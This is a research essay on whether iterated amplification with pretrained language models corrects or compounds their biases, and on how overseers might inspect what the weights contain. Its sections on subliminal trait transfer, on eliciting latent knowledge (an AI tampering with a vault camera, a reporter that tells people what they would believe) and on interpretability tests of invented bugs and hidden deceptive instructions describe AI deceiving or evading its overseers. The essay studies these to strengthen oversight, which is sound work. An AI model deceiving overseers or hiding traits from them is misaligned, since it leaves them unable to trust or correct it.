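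## Whether repeated rounds correct or compound what pretraining put in

A wrong answer from the pretrained weights does limited harm if a model gives it only once, but in amplification the answer also helps train the next model. If H catches the mistake, later rounds start from a better model. If H misses it, the mistake is in both the training examples and the pretrained weights that the next model starts from.

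### The same starting belief, applied again

Cognitive scientists study iterated learning, in which each person in a chain learns from examples that the previous person produced. They use it to explain how small biases can come to shape a whole language. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply the same mathematics to language models. Each generation starts with the same prior P₀(h), which is how likely pretraining and the prompt make each hypothesis h. It then sees examples d from its predecessor and updates by Bayes' rule:

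P(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) · P₀(h).

Each new generation produces examples, and the next combines them with the same prior, P₀(h), even though the prior contains no new evidence after the first step.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that pretraining leaves a model with odds of 1.5 to 1 that a long excuse softens a refusal rather than gives offence. Suppose also that each new generation treats its predecessor's odds as independent evidence and multiplies them by its own 1.5. Over four further rounds, the odds rise to 2.25, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.6 to 1. The probability has risen from 60% to 88% without any new evidence about how people react to long excuses.

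Real generations pass on examples rather than odds, so the result depends on how each one chooses the belief behind its examples. Suppose each passes on two verdicts about notes, and each verdict fits its belief 80% of the time. A generation that always adopts the more probable belief will think excuses help unless both verdicts go against that idea. Both will go against it 4% of the time if the previous generation held the idea and 64% of the time if it held the rival one. In the long run, 90% of generations will think excuses help. If each generation instead picks a belief at random, in proportion to its probability, the share stays at 60%. Repetition therefore amplifies a bias when each generation adopts the more probable belief, and otherwise may only preserve it.

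Ren and colleagues prove that if each generation commits to a belief, then after enough rounds the chain settles on the belief that the prior favours, or at least on a local peak of the prior. They argue that language models learning from examples in a prompt behave in roughly this way, though they accept that practical systems don't meet all their assumptions. In their experiments, models settled on one belief faster at a lower temperature, which makes a model choose likely words more often.

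### What a check between rounds can remove

Amplification differs from a simple chain of models because H examines and combines answers between one model and the next. Ren and colleagues propose a similar remedy, an "interaction phase", in which a test rules out hypotheses that fail at the task before a generation passes anything on.

One experiment tested repeated rounds on a puzzle in which certain objects turn on a light. A model saw eight examples and wrote a rule for what each object does. It then produced new examples from its rule, and the next generation worked out a rule from those. With an older version of GPT-3.5 and no check, the final rules explained an average of 4.8 of the original eight examples. The average was 7.0 when the model checked its own rule against those examples in each generation, and 7.7 when an outside program did the checking.

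The check did much less to correct a bias that fitted the examples. Ren and colleagues had named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment, which made the model favour rules in which the screen doesn't turn on the light. The eight examples were equally consistent with a different rule. Without a check, 70% of the final rules contained the favoured idea, and with the outside program 80% did. Ren and colleagues wanted the final rules to reflect this bias and counted the result as a success. An overseer trying to remove the bias would have failed, because the program could reject only rules that the examples contradicted.

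In another experiment, the researchers had models invent acronyms and expected them to favour ones that are also common words. When half of the starting examples were common words, the share rose to about 96%. When the researchers passed on only uncommon ones, the share stayed at about 50%. They also trained Llama 2 over many rounds on its own replies, which another model had ranked for helpfulness, and the replies grew much longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers limited this without much loss of helpfulness, though a stronger version of the instruction made the replies less helpful. The researchers could write that instruction only because the bias towards length was already known, and the paper leaves open how to restrain a bias that nobody has identified.

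H can make the loop correct a belief if H's judgments bear on it. In the excuses example, suppose H's corrections favour the right belief by 2 to 1 in each round. Each round then multiplies the odds for the wrong belief by 1.5/2, so after four further rounds they fall from 1.5:1 to about 0.47:1. If H never comments on excuses, or shares the model's view of them, the odds climb to 7.6:1 as before. The same loop can therefore correct one belief while compounding another. Contrary evidence is likely to turn up for a mistaken date, but it may not for the habit of treating men as the standard case in medicine.

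### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An overseer who reads every answer may still miss what the answers teach. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that has no apparent connection with it, and they called this subliminal learning. The usual experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, goes like this:

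1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a student on the rest. The student is a copy of the same model and never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal. When the effect occurs, it says "cat" much more often than before.

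The same thing can happen when the data is code or written reasoning, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). The paper attributes this to the student learning a steering vector, a fixed push to its internal activity that shifts its behaviour towards the teacher's. The trait can also be harmful.

Cloud and colleagues have a proof that suggests why a shared starting model matters. A simplified version for one small training step begins with a teacher whose weights are θ₀ + Δ, where θ₀ is the shared start and Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, its output differs from the starting model's by about JΔ, where J records how much each weight affects the output. A student at θ₀ that takes a small step of size η to match the teacher changes its weights by about η JᵀJΔ. The part of this change that lies along Δ is proportional to

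Δᵀ JᵀJ Δ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the input, the student moves towards the teacher or gets no closer, but never moves away. A student with different weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The proof is limited in another way too, since *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that it assumes a single step from the shared weights, while real training takes many.

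Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to get traits to pass between different models. More recent experiments show that a shared start helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models whose pretraining histories are public. They fine-tuned students on numbers from teachers that favoured an animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from ordinary models. For the Pythia family, and for pairs that mixed it with the OLMo family, they found:

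| What teacher and student shared | Students that favoured the animal more than every control did | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| The random weights before pretraining, but not the order of the pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of the text, but not the random weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
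| Neither, within the Pythia family | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, with one model from each family | 14% | 2.5 points |

Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. Replacing the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo.

It is less clear how often subliminal learning would happen by accident. Nief and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one setting, wolves appeared in about 50% of a student model's answers when the prompt matched the one from training, but in only 13% to 20% when it didn't, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get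 the effect while training all the weights, so it isn't purely a product of LoRA, but their model had only 160 million weights.

Amplification with a pretrained model can come close to the conditions in the top row of the table. If every student starts from the same pretrained weights, and copies of the previous student write most of the answers, teacher and student differ only in what earlier rounds taught. H could read every answer without noticing that they carry a trait. H can partly interrupt this by writing the final answers personally, but H′, the model that usually replaces H, may start from the same weights.

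Every student already has the pretrained knowledge, so subliminal learning matters more for habits that appear after pretraining, such as wording answers so that a tired overseer will approve them. Starting each student from a different company's model would weaken the transfer of these habits, but that model would bring unaudited knowledge of its own.

Developers may be able to detect some of these inherited habits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that fine-tunes a student on several datasets from one teacher and looks for the weight change they all share. The datasets cover different tasks, so the shared change is likely to reflect the inherited trait. But the method measures changes from the starting weights, so it can't reveal anything already present in them.

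### Fresh starts and continued training

In each round, developers can train the student from a fresh copy of the pretrained model or keep training the previous student. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) compared these two methods by giving models one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and superstitious optimism, and then training each generation on the previous one's output.

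With fresh starts, the traits mostly faded or stayed level. Only 12 of the 270 trials with model-written documents showed a clear increase. In the chat experiments, changing the random seed usually removed any increase, and the writing tended to degrade as the trait grew. One model that was supposed to become more optimistic produced mostly lucky emojis. This breakdown resembles model collapse, the loss of quality that can follow many rounds of training on generated text.

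The results were more worrying when the researchers kept training the same weights, teaching the model in each round to prefer its own latest replies to the original model's. Traits often grew stronger from round to round, and a judge model still rated many of the replies as coherent. When the researchers reset the weights in each round, this growth almost always disappeared. The experiments were small and covered only a few model families, but they support resetting the weights as a precaution.

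A trait passed from model to model can take many generations to fade. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to favour owls, then passed the preference through ten generations by training a fresh copy of the original model each time, using only numbers. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals, the next generation in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The untouched model never mentioned them in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity was still shifted towards the first model's. They had picked two of the three chains because those teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

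These results seem to conflict with the theory of iterated learning, which predicts that a bias will grow when every generation has the same prior. They may be compatible, because Roe and colleagues added their traits after pretraining. The starting model had less of those traits, so each fresh copy of it moved the chain back towards that lower level. In the theory, the biases belong to the starting model itself, so every fresh copy has them in full.

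If so, a fresh start protects the loop against what goes wrong in later rounds, but not against what pretraining put in. It can also lose corrections made in earlier rounds. Suppose H teaches one student that trials in young men are weak evidence about iron supplements for women. The next student starts from the pretrained weights, which still carry the assumption that men are the standard case, and can learn the correction only from its training answers. Unless questions of this kind come up in every round, the correction may fade as the owls did. Continuing to train the first student would keep the correction, along with anything undesirable that student had learned at the same time.

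### Whether the loop adds ability

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) describes a similar loop, in which a language model reasons about questions and is then trained on its own conclusions. To the extent that a pretrained model simulates a person, this resembles amplification, except that no human overseer chooses the subquestions or judges the results.

Such a loop can gain accuracy by keeping the model's most frequent answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer otherwise. The majority of 21 attempts will be right about 83% of the time, so training on the majority answer should improve the model. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 17% of the time, and training on it makes the model worse. Voting strengthens whichever answer was already more common, much as iterated learning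 does with beliefs.

Developers avoid this problem in mathematics and programming by checking answers automatically. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly doesn't. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

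A hypothetical example with two problems shows why k, the number of attempts, matters. Before RLVR, a model solves each problem in 1% of attempts. Afterwards, it solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the original model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only one.

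Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raised models' scores on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems they solved when given many attempts. They saw this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one training run, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than the same model after RLVR. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had got right and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve.

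The same researchers found that distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, can add ability. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning did better than its base model however many attempts the two were given. In amplification, the teacher is H working with copies of the student's predecessor rather than a stronger model, so distillation can add ability in this way only if that group can solve problems that a single copy would almost never solve.

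Deep Cogito, which builds on open pretrained models, claimed in 2025 to have improved them through amplification. Higher first-attempt scores would not be enough to show new ability. A better test would check whether the original models could solve the same problems if given hundreds of attempts.

The limit partly comes from how RLVR learns. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a common method scores each attempt i by comparing its reward rᵢ with the group's average r̄:

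Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where σ is the spread of rewards in the group and ε is a small constant. If every attempt fails, every rᵢ is 0, so every Âᵢ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. To get past this, they picked 20 problems around the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts and had a teacher write out the reasoning for them. The model learned from these solutions before a round of RLVR, and they repeated the whole procedure three times. On average, the models then solved 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 attempts than their base models did, while ordinary RLVR led to a slight fall. The limit can therefore move, but here it took help from outside the loop.

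Another reply is that getting better at small steps can amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes a model better at subtasks it can already do and combines them into chains of reasoning the base model didn't have. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete the chain about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost always fail. If training raises accuracy on each step to 95%, the model will complete the chain 36% of the time without having learned any new step.

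Research described in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) suggests that rewarding parts of a solution may help with problems that a model never solves at first, which is close to the case for amplification. It is more doubtful that models can learn completely new skills. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites evidence that models learn to combine skills from pretraining, but considers it unclear how far they can learn others. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a consensus that RLVR may unlock new behaviour near the edge of what a base model can do.

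Yue and colleagues tested base models with at most 32 billion weights, so their results don't set a limit for today's strongest models. They also tested only tasks with checkable answers. No program can check judgments of tone, so for those the loop has to rely on H's judgment or on the model's agreement with itself, and relying on self-agreement tends to strengthen whatever pretraining favoured.

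### Where the fault would lie

More recently, Dai asked what the rise of RLVR implies for amplification. He had the impression that language models, even after training on nearly all human output, don't reason well enough for repeated amplification to make them arbitrarily capable, and that AI companies turned to RLVR for this reason. He asked whether this was wrong and, if not, whether the fault lay in the models, in human reasoning, or in reasoning itself. A fault in human reasoning would mean that HCH was never going to work, and a fault in reasoning itself would mean that no reasoner can improve without limit just by repetition.

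One reply attributed the failure to a deficiency in the models that developers could fix, but held that HCH would also run into a limit. Reasoning can't make up for missing evidence, and collecting more evidence is often far easier than reasoning out the answer. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until even perfect reasoning can't predict the outcome. Christiano gives a similar example of a random function in someone's brain, which no number of copies could work out for themselves. This limit counts against the claim that amplification can reach any level of capability, but amplification would be useful long before that if it let people oversee systems more capable than themselves.

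The same reply questioned how far RLVR is an alternative, since much of its success comes from letting a model work something out slowly and then training it to do so faster, which is also the basic idea of amplification. Another commenter accepted this but added that a model needs a good sense of which lines of thought are promising before it starts, because there are so many to explore. The internet holds enough checkable mathematics and code for a model to acquire this sense at a human level, and the loop can then refine it somewhat further, though not indefinitely. On this view, how far the loop can improve a model depends on this tacit knowledge from pretraining.

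A further reply disputed that models have trained on nearly all human output. It cited an estimate that the web contains up to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality text, while DeepSeek V3 trained on 14.8 trillion and Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, each less than a tenth of that. The figures weaken Dai's premise but don't refute it, because the remaining text may largely repeat what the models have already learned.

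This commenter also suspected that HCH and language models share a weakness. A person who thinks about a question for a week builds up intuitions about it and keeps them, but each copy in HCH starts fresh and receives only what earlier copies wrote down. This is Dai's original objection about translation, applied to skill acquired while working on a problem. Pretraining can't supply these intuitions, because nobody had them when the training text was written. Distillation could preserve some of them by training the next model on what the copies worked out, but only to the extent that they show in the copies' answers.

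## Whether knowledge in the weights can be inspected

Further rounds of amplification can correct a mistaken belief from pretraining only if someone notices it. Overseers would notice more of these mistakes if they could find out what a model has learned before that knowledge affects an answer. The simplest way is to ask the model, but its answer may contain only what a person would believe, even when the model has learned more.

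### Why asking isn't enough

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, uses camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted footage people would like. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera could produce perfect footage.

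The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the footage so well. Christiano and his co-authors therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would often get the answers wrong on the hardest cases, so they would train the reporter on cases where a weak AI system operates the vault and they can see exactly what happened.

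Barnes's worry about models trained on human answers applies here, because two different reporters would pass this training. One translates the predictor's information about the diamond into English. The other works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. Training covers only situations where both give the same answer, so more examples of the same kind wouldn't favour one over the other. Mistakes in the training answers would even favour the second reporter. If tampering had fooled people in 1% of 100,000 cases, the first reporter would disagree with 1,000 of their answers and the second with none.

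Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the honest reporter, since translating what the predictor already represents may be the most natural way to answer. They still reject this training method because they want one that works in the worst case, so a single coherent story of how it could fail rules it out. An overseer who can tolerate occasional failures could reasonably accept a weaker standard.

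Amplification lets people answer harder questions, so they can train on some situations they couldn't before. The problem remains wherever the model knows something the amplified overseer doesn't, and with a pretrained model this is likely from the first round.

Honest reporting would also do little to help the woman asking about iron supplements. If the model treats men as the standard case, its honest answer can be that the trials in young men are relevant to her. The overseer would learn what the model has learned, but would still have to find out whether it is true.

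### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model can also describe its own method wrongly when the task is easy and it has no reason to mislead anyone. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, while another works out its last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95. But when asked how it got 95, the model describes the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

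Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of calculating. Cunningham describes a similar gap in people, who judge by one set of weights and report another. In an amplification tree, H might ask a copy why it considered two groups of patients similar and get a textbook answer that had no part in the judgment.

The evidence for the two paths comes from a method that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used to trace the model's computation:

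1. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network. It has 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. For one prompt at a time, they traced which features influenced which others and the answer, and kept the most important links.
3. They changed the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether its answer changed as the traced links predicted.

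For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced its Texas features with California ones, its output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, though the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each prompt took a few hours of human work, though it was only tens of words long. At three hours each, tracing the 50,000 answers in the earlier literature search example would take one person about 75 years. The prompts in that search would also be much longer, since each would include at least an abstract.

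Different researchers may also describe the same skill differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three other models represent numbers as positions on a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these positions, much as someone can add hours by moving round a clock face. These models may work differently from Claude, or the two accounts may describe similar processes at different levels of detail. A successful intervention shows that the model uses something the description captures, but the description may still be incomplete.

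Tracing can still find signals that would be useful to an overseer. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer factual questions by default, and features for familiar names suppress this refusal. It answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but not about an unknown "Michael Batkin". Artificially activating the familiarity features made it claim that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention if the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. An overseer could use this signal to find calls where the model is probably guessing, but the signal wouldn't expose a common mistake about a familiar subject.

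### The words a model is ready to use

A cheaper method looks for concepts that the model could put into words, whether or not it does so. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, calls this method the Jacobian lens. Let h_{ℓ,t} be the model's internal activity at layer ℓ and position t in a text. The researchers calculated how a small change there would affect the final layer at that position and every later one, t′, and averaged the results over positions and a thousand prompts:

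J_ℓ = average of ∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}.

Multiplying the activity at one position by J_ℓ, then applying the model's usual conversion from final activity to words, gives a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out the activity's general tendency to make the model mention a concept, rather than its effect in one particular text.

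To test whether the model uses these concepts, the researchers swapped one for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the word "spider" appears in the readings partway through. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions.

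About 25 of these patterns are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. But they matter more for reasoning than that share suggests. In a test on 90 two-step questions, the researchers split the model's representation of the intermediate concept into a readable part and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. When they also prevented the remainder from affecting the readable part, swapping the remainder changed the answer as expected in 6% of cases.

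The readings can also reveal something the model leaves out of its answer, as in the vault example. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received made-up search results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its reply without explaining why. Words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud" dominated the readings at a position inside the search results. The model had apparently recognised an attempt to manipulate it.

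### Skills that leave the readings unchanged

The readable part is less useful for inspecting tacit skill. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activity. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readings during all these tasks, so its presence there didn't show that the model was using it.

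Sometimes the knowledge doesn't appear in the readings at all. When the model continued text with fixed-width lines, it broke them in about the right places, but the readings contained no character counts. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and numbers did appear in the readings. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but a similar swap didn't affect where the model broke its lines. The model can therefore report a line's length while using a separate process to decide where to end it, much as it can describe carrying the 1 while adding in a different way.

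When the researchers removed the strongest readable patterns, the model got much worse at translation, summarizing and multi-step reasoning. It stayed almost as good at judging whether a text is positive or negative and at picking the odd one out of a group. The translation result is encouraging because it suggests that at least some of a translator's work passes through concepts that people can read. But the judgments an overseer most needs explained resemble the tasks that were almost unaffected. Deciding whether a note sounds cold resembles judging whether a text is positive or negative, and deciding whether two groups of patients are similar resembles picking the odd one out.

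The lens also misses concepts that don't match a single word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, and it lists the concepts it detects without showing how they relate. A list containing "men", "women" and "similar" wouldn't show which groups the model treats as similar. The researchers can't interpret some readings, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers don't claim that monitoring the readings is enough to catch harmful plans, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass the part of the model's computation that the lens can read.

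The method's main advantage is that it takes little compute. Developers calculate J_ℓ once for each layer, and each reading then takes one matrix multiplication per layer, so they could apply it to every call in an amplification tree. It isn't limited to Anthropic's models, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Reading the output is harder, because the ten highest-ranked words at each of 25 layers, for each token of a 400-token abstract, come to 100,000 words, and 50,000 such calls would produce five billion.

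Software could search these lists for words such as "fake", but it would find only what someone had thought to look for. A missing consideration, such as the patient's sex in the iron example, would be especially hard to notice. The researchers also tried the lens in an automated auditing system. If another language model reads the lists, what it flags as suspicious also depends on unaudited knowledge.

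### Recovering assumptions from answers

An overseer can also study a model's assumptions from its outputs. Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, recovered some of GPT-4's priors, the probabilities it assigns before it is given any evidence. They measured these priors using iterated learning, a process that can also amplify a bias over repeated rounds.

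To estimate GPT-4's prior over men's lifespans, researchers gave the model a man's age and prompted it to predict how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction, and prompted it again. In one illustration, the model predicts 78 for a man of 51. The next age drawn is 32, for which it predicts 89. The researchers ran 100 of these chains for 12 steps each and treated the final predictions as a sample from the model's prior.

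This works if GPT-4 combines evidence with its prior by Bayes' rule and picks an answer at random in proportion to its probability. Suppose a hypothesis h comes from the prior p(h), and the next piece of data d from p(d | h). Drawing a new hypothesis h′ from p(h′ | d) gives it the probability

Σ_d p(h′ | d) · Σ_h p(d | h) p(h) = Σ_d p(h′ | d) p(d) = p(h′).

The prior therefore stays the same from one step to the next, and a chain that starts elsewhere should approach it. The chains for lifespans had settled by the second step, while the chains for film earnings took 11 steps. To avoid exaggerating the prior, Zhu and Griffiths set the temperature to 1, which keeps the model's answers varied.

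Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's priors with those that earlier researchers had recovered from people with the same method. In one task, the model judged how strongly a protein affects a gene, after seeing results for 16 DNA fragments exposed to the protein and 16 that were not. Its priors about the strength of causes closely resembled the overall pattern in people. They also found broad agreement for coin flips and everyday quantities such as cake baking times. The recovered priors could also explain GPT-4's decisions better than a prior that treats every value as equally likely. This is a more direct check that the recovered priors describe the model.

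Agreement with people doesn't make a prior correct, since people can be wrong in the same way. The method also can't distinguish the two reporters in the vault example on questions where they give the same answers. And it requires a known rule for generating data from each hypothesis. Such a rule is obvious for coin flips, but nobody has one for how a cold person writes a letter.

The method could help in the iron example if someone thought to compare the sexes. A tester could tell the model how many of ten women benefited from a supplement and ask what share of all women would. The tester would use the model's estimate to generate results for another ten women, repeat this until the chains settled, and then do the same for men. If the two priors were almost identical, the model would probably be overlooking a relevant difference.

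Measuring one prior with 100 chains of 12 steps takes 1,200 calls. Checking each of 50,000 answers separately would take 60 million calls, but many answers depend on the same assumptions, so a tester could measure each prior once and reuse it across the whole tree. However, the prompts asked for a single number without explanation, and the model may rely on different assumptions when it answers a longer question.

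### Controlling what goes into the weights

Developers could control the text that supplies a model's knowledge instead of searching for that knowledge after pretraining. To measure what particular documents contribute, they could train two models from the same random weights on the same text, except that one run would leave out those documents, and then compare the models' answers. This comparison doesn't require anyone to read the weights.

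Filtering the training data is most promising for knowledge that appears in a limited set of recognisable documents, such as instructions for a specialised procedure. Even then, a filter that catches 99% of a million relevant documents leaves 10,000, and the model may infer some of the missing content from related material. Filtering is much less promising for assumptions found throughout ordinary writing, such as treating men as the standard case. Removing every trace of that assumption might discard much of what the model could learn about medicine.

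They could instead add text to counteract the assumption. The Jacobian lens researchers tried something similar after pretraining, with Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted records of the model's work, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on reflections that drew on a document Anthropic had written about how its models should behave. They then tested whether the model would admit to having invented a software bug, scoring its dishonesty from 0 to 1, where 1 means presenting the bug as real. Its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though the test didn't ask it to reflect. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also appeared more often in the lens readings. When the researchers removed 176 patterns corresponding to such words, the score rose back to 0.22.

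The researchers knew what they had added, could see related concepts in the model's activity, and could show that the improvement depended on those concepts. But on a second test, with hidden instructions to deceive users, training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the patterns raised it only to 0.23. Some of training's effect probably came through changes that their list of words or the lens had missed. So even when developers choose the text, they may not be able to find everything a model learned from it.

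Controlling the training text adds no computation to the calls in an amplification tree, because developers do it before the tree runs. But training a large model again for each comparison is expensive, which would limit developers to a few broad questions. Filtering can also weaken a model's tacit skill. A developer who removed every letter and story with unexamined assumptions would also remove most of the examples from which a model learns what makes a refusal sound kind.
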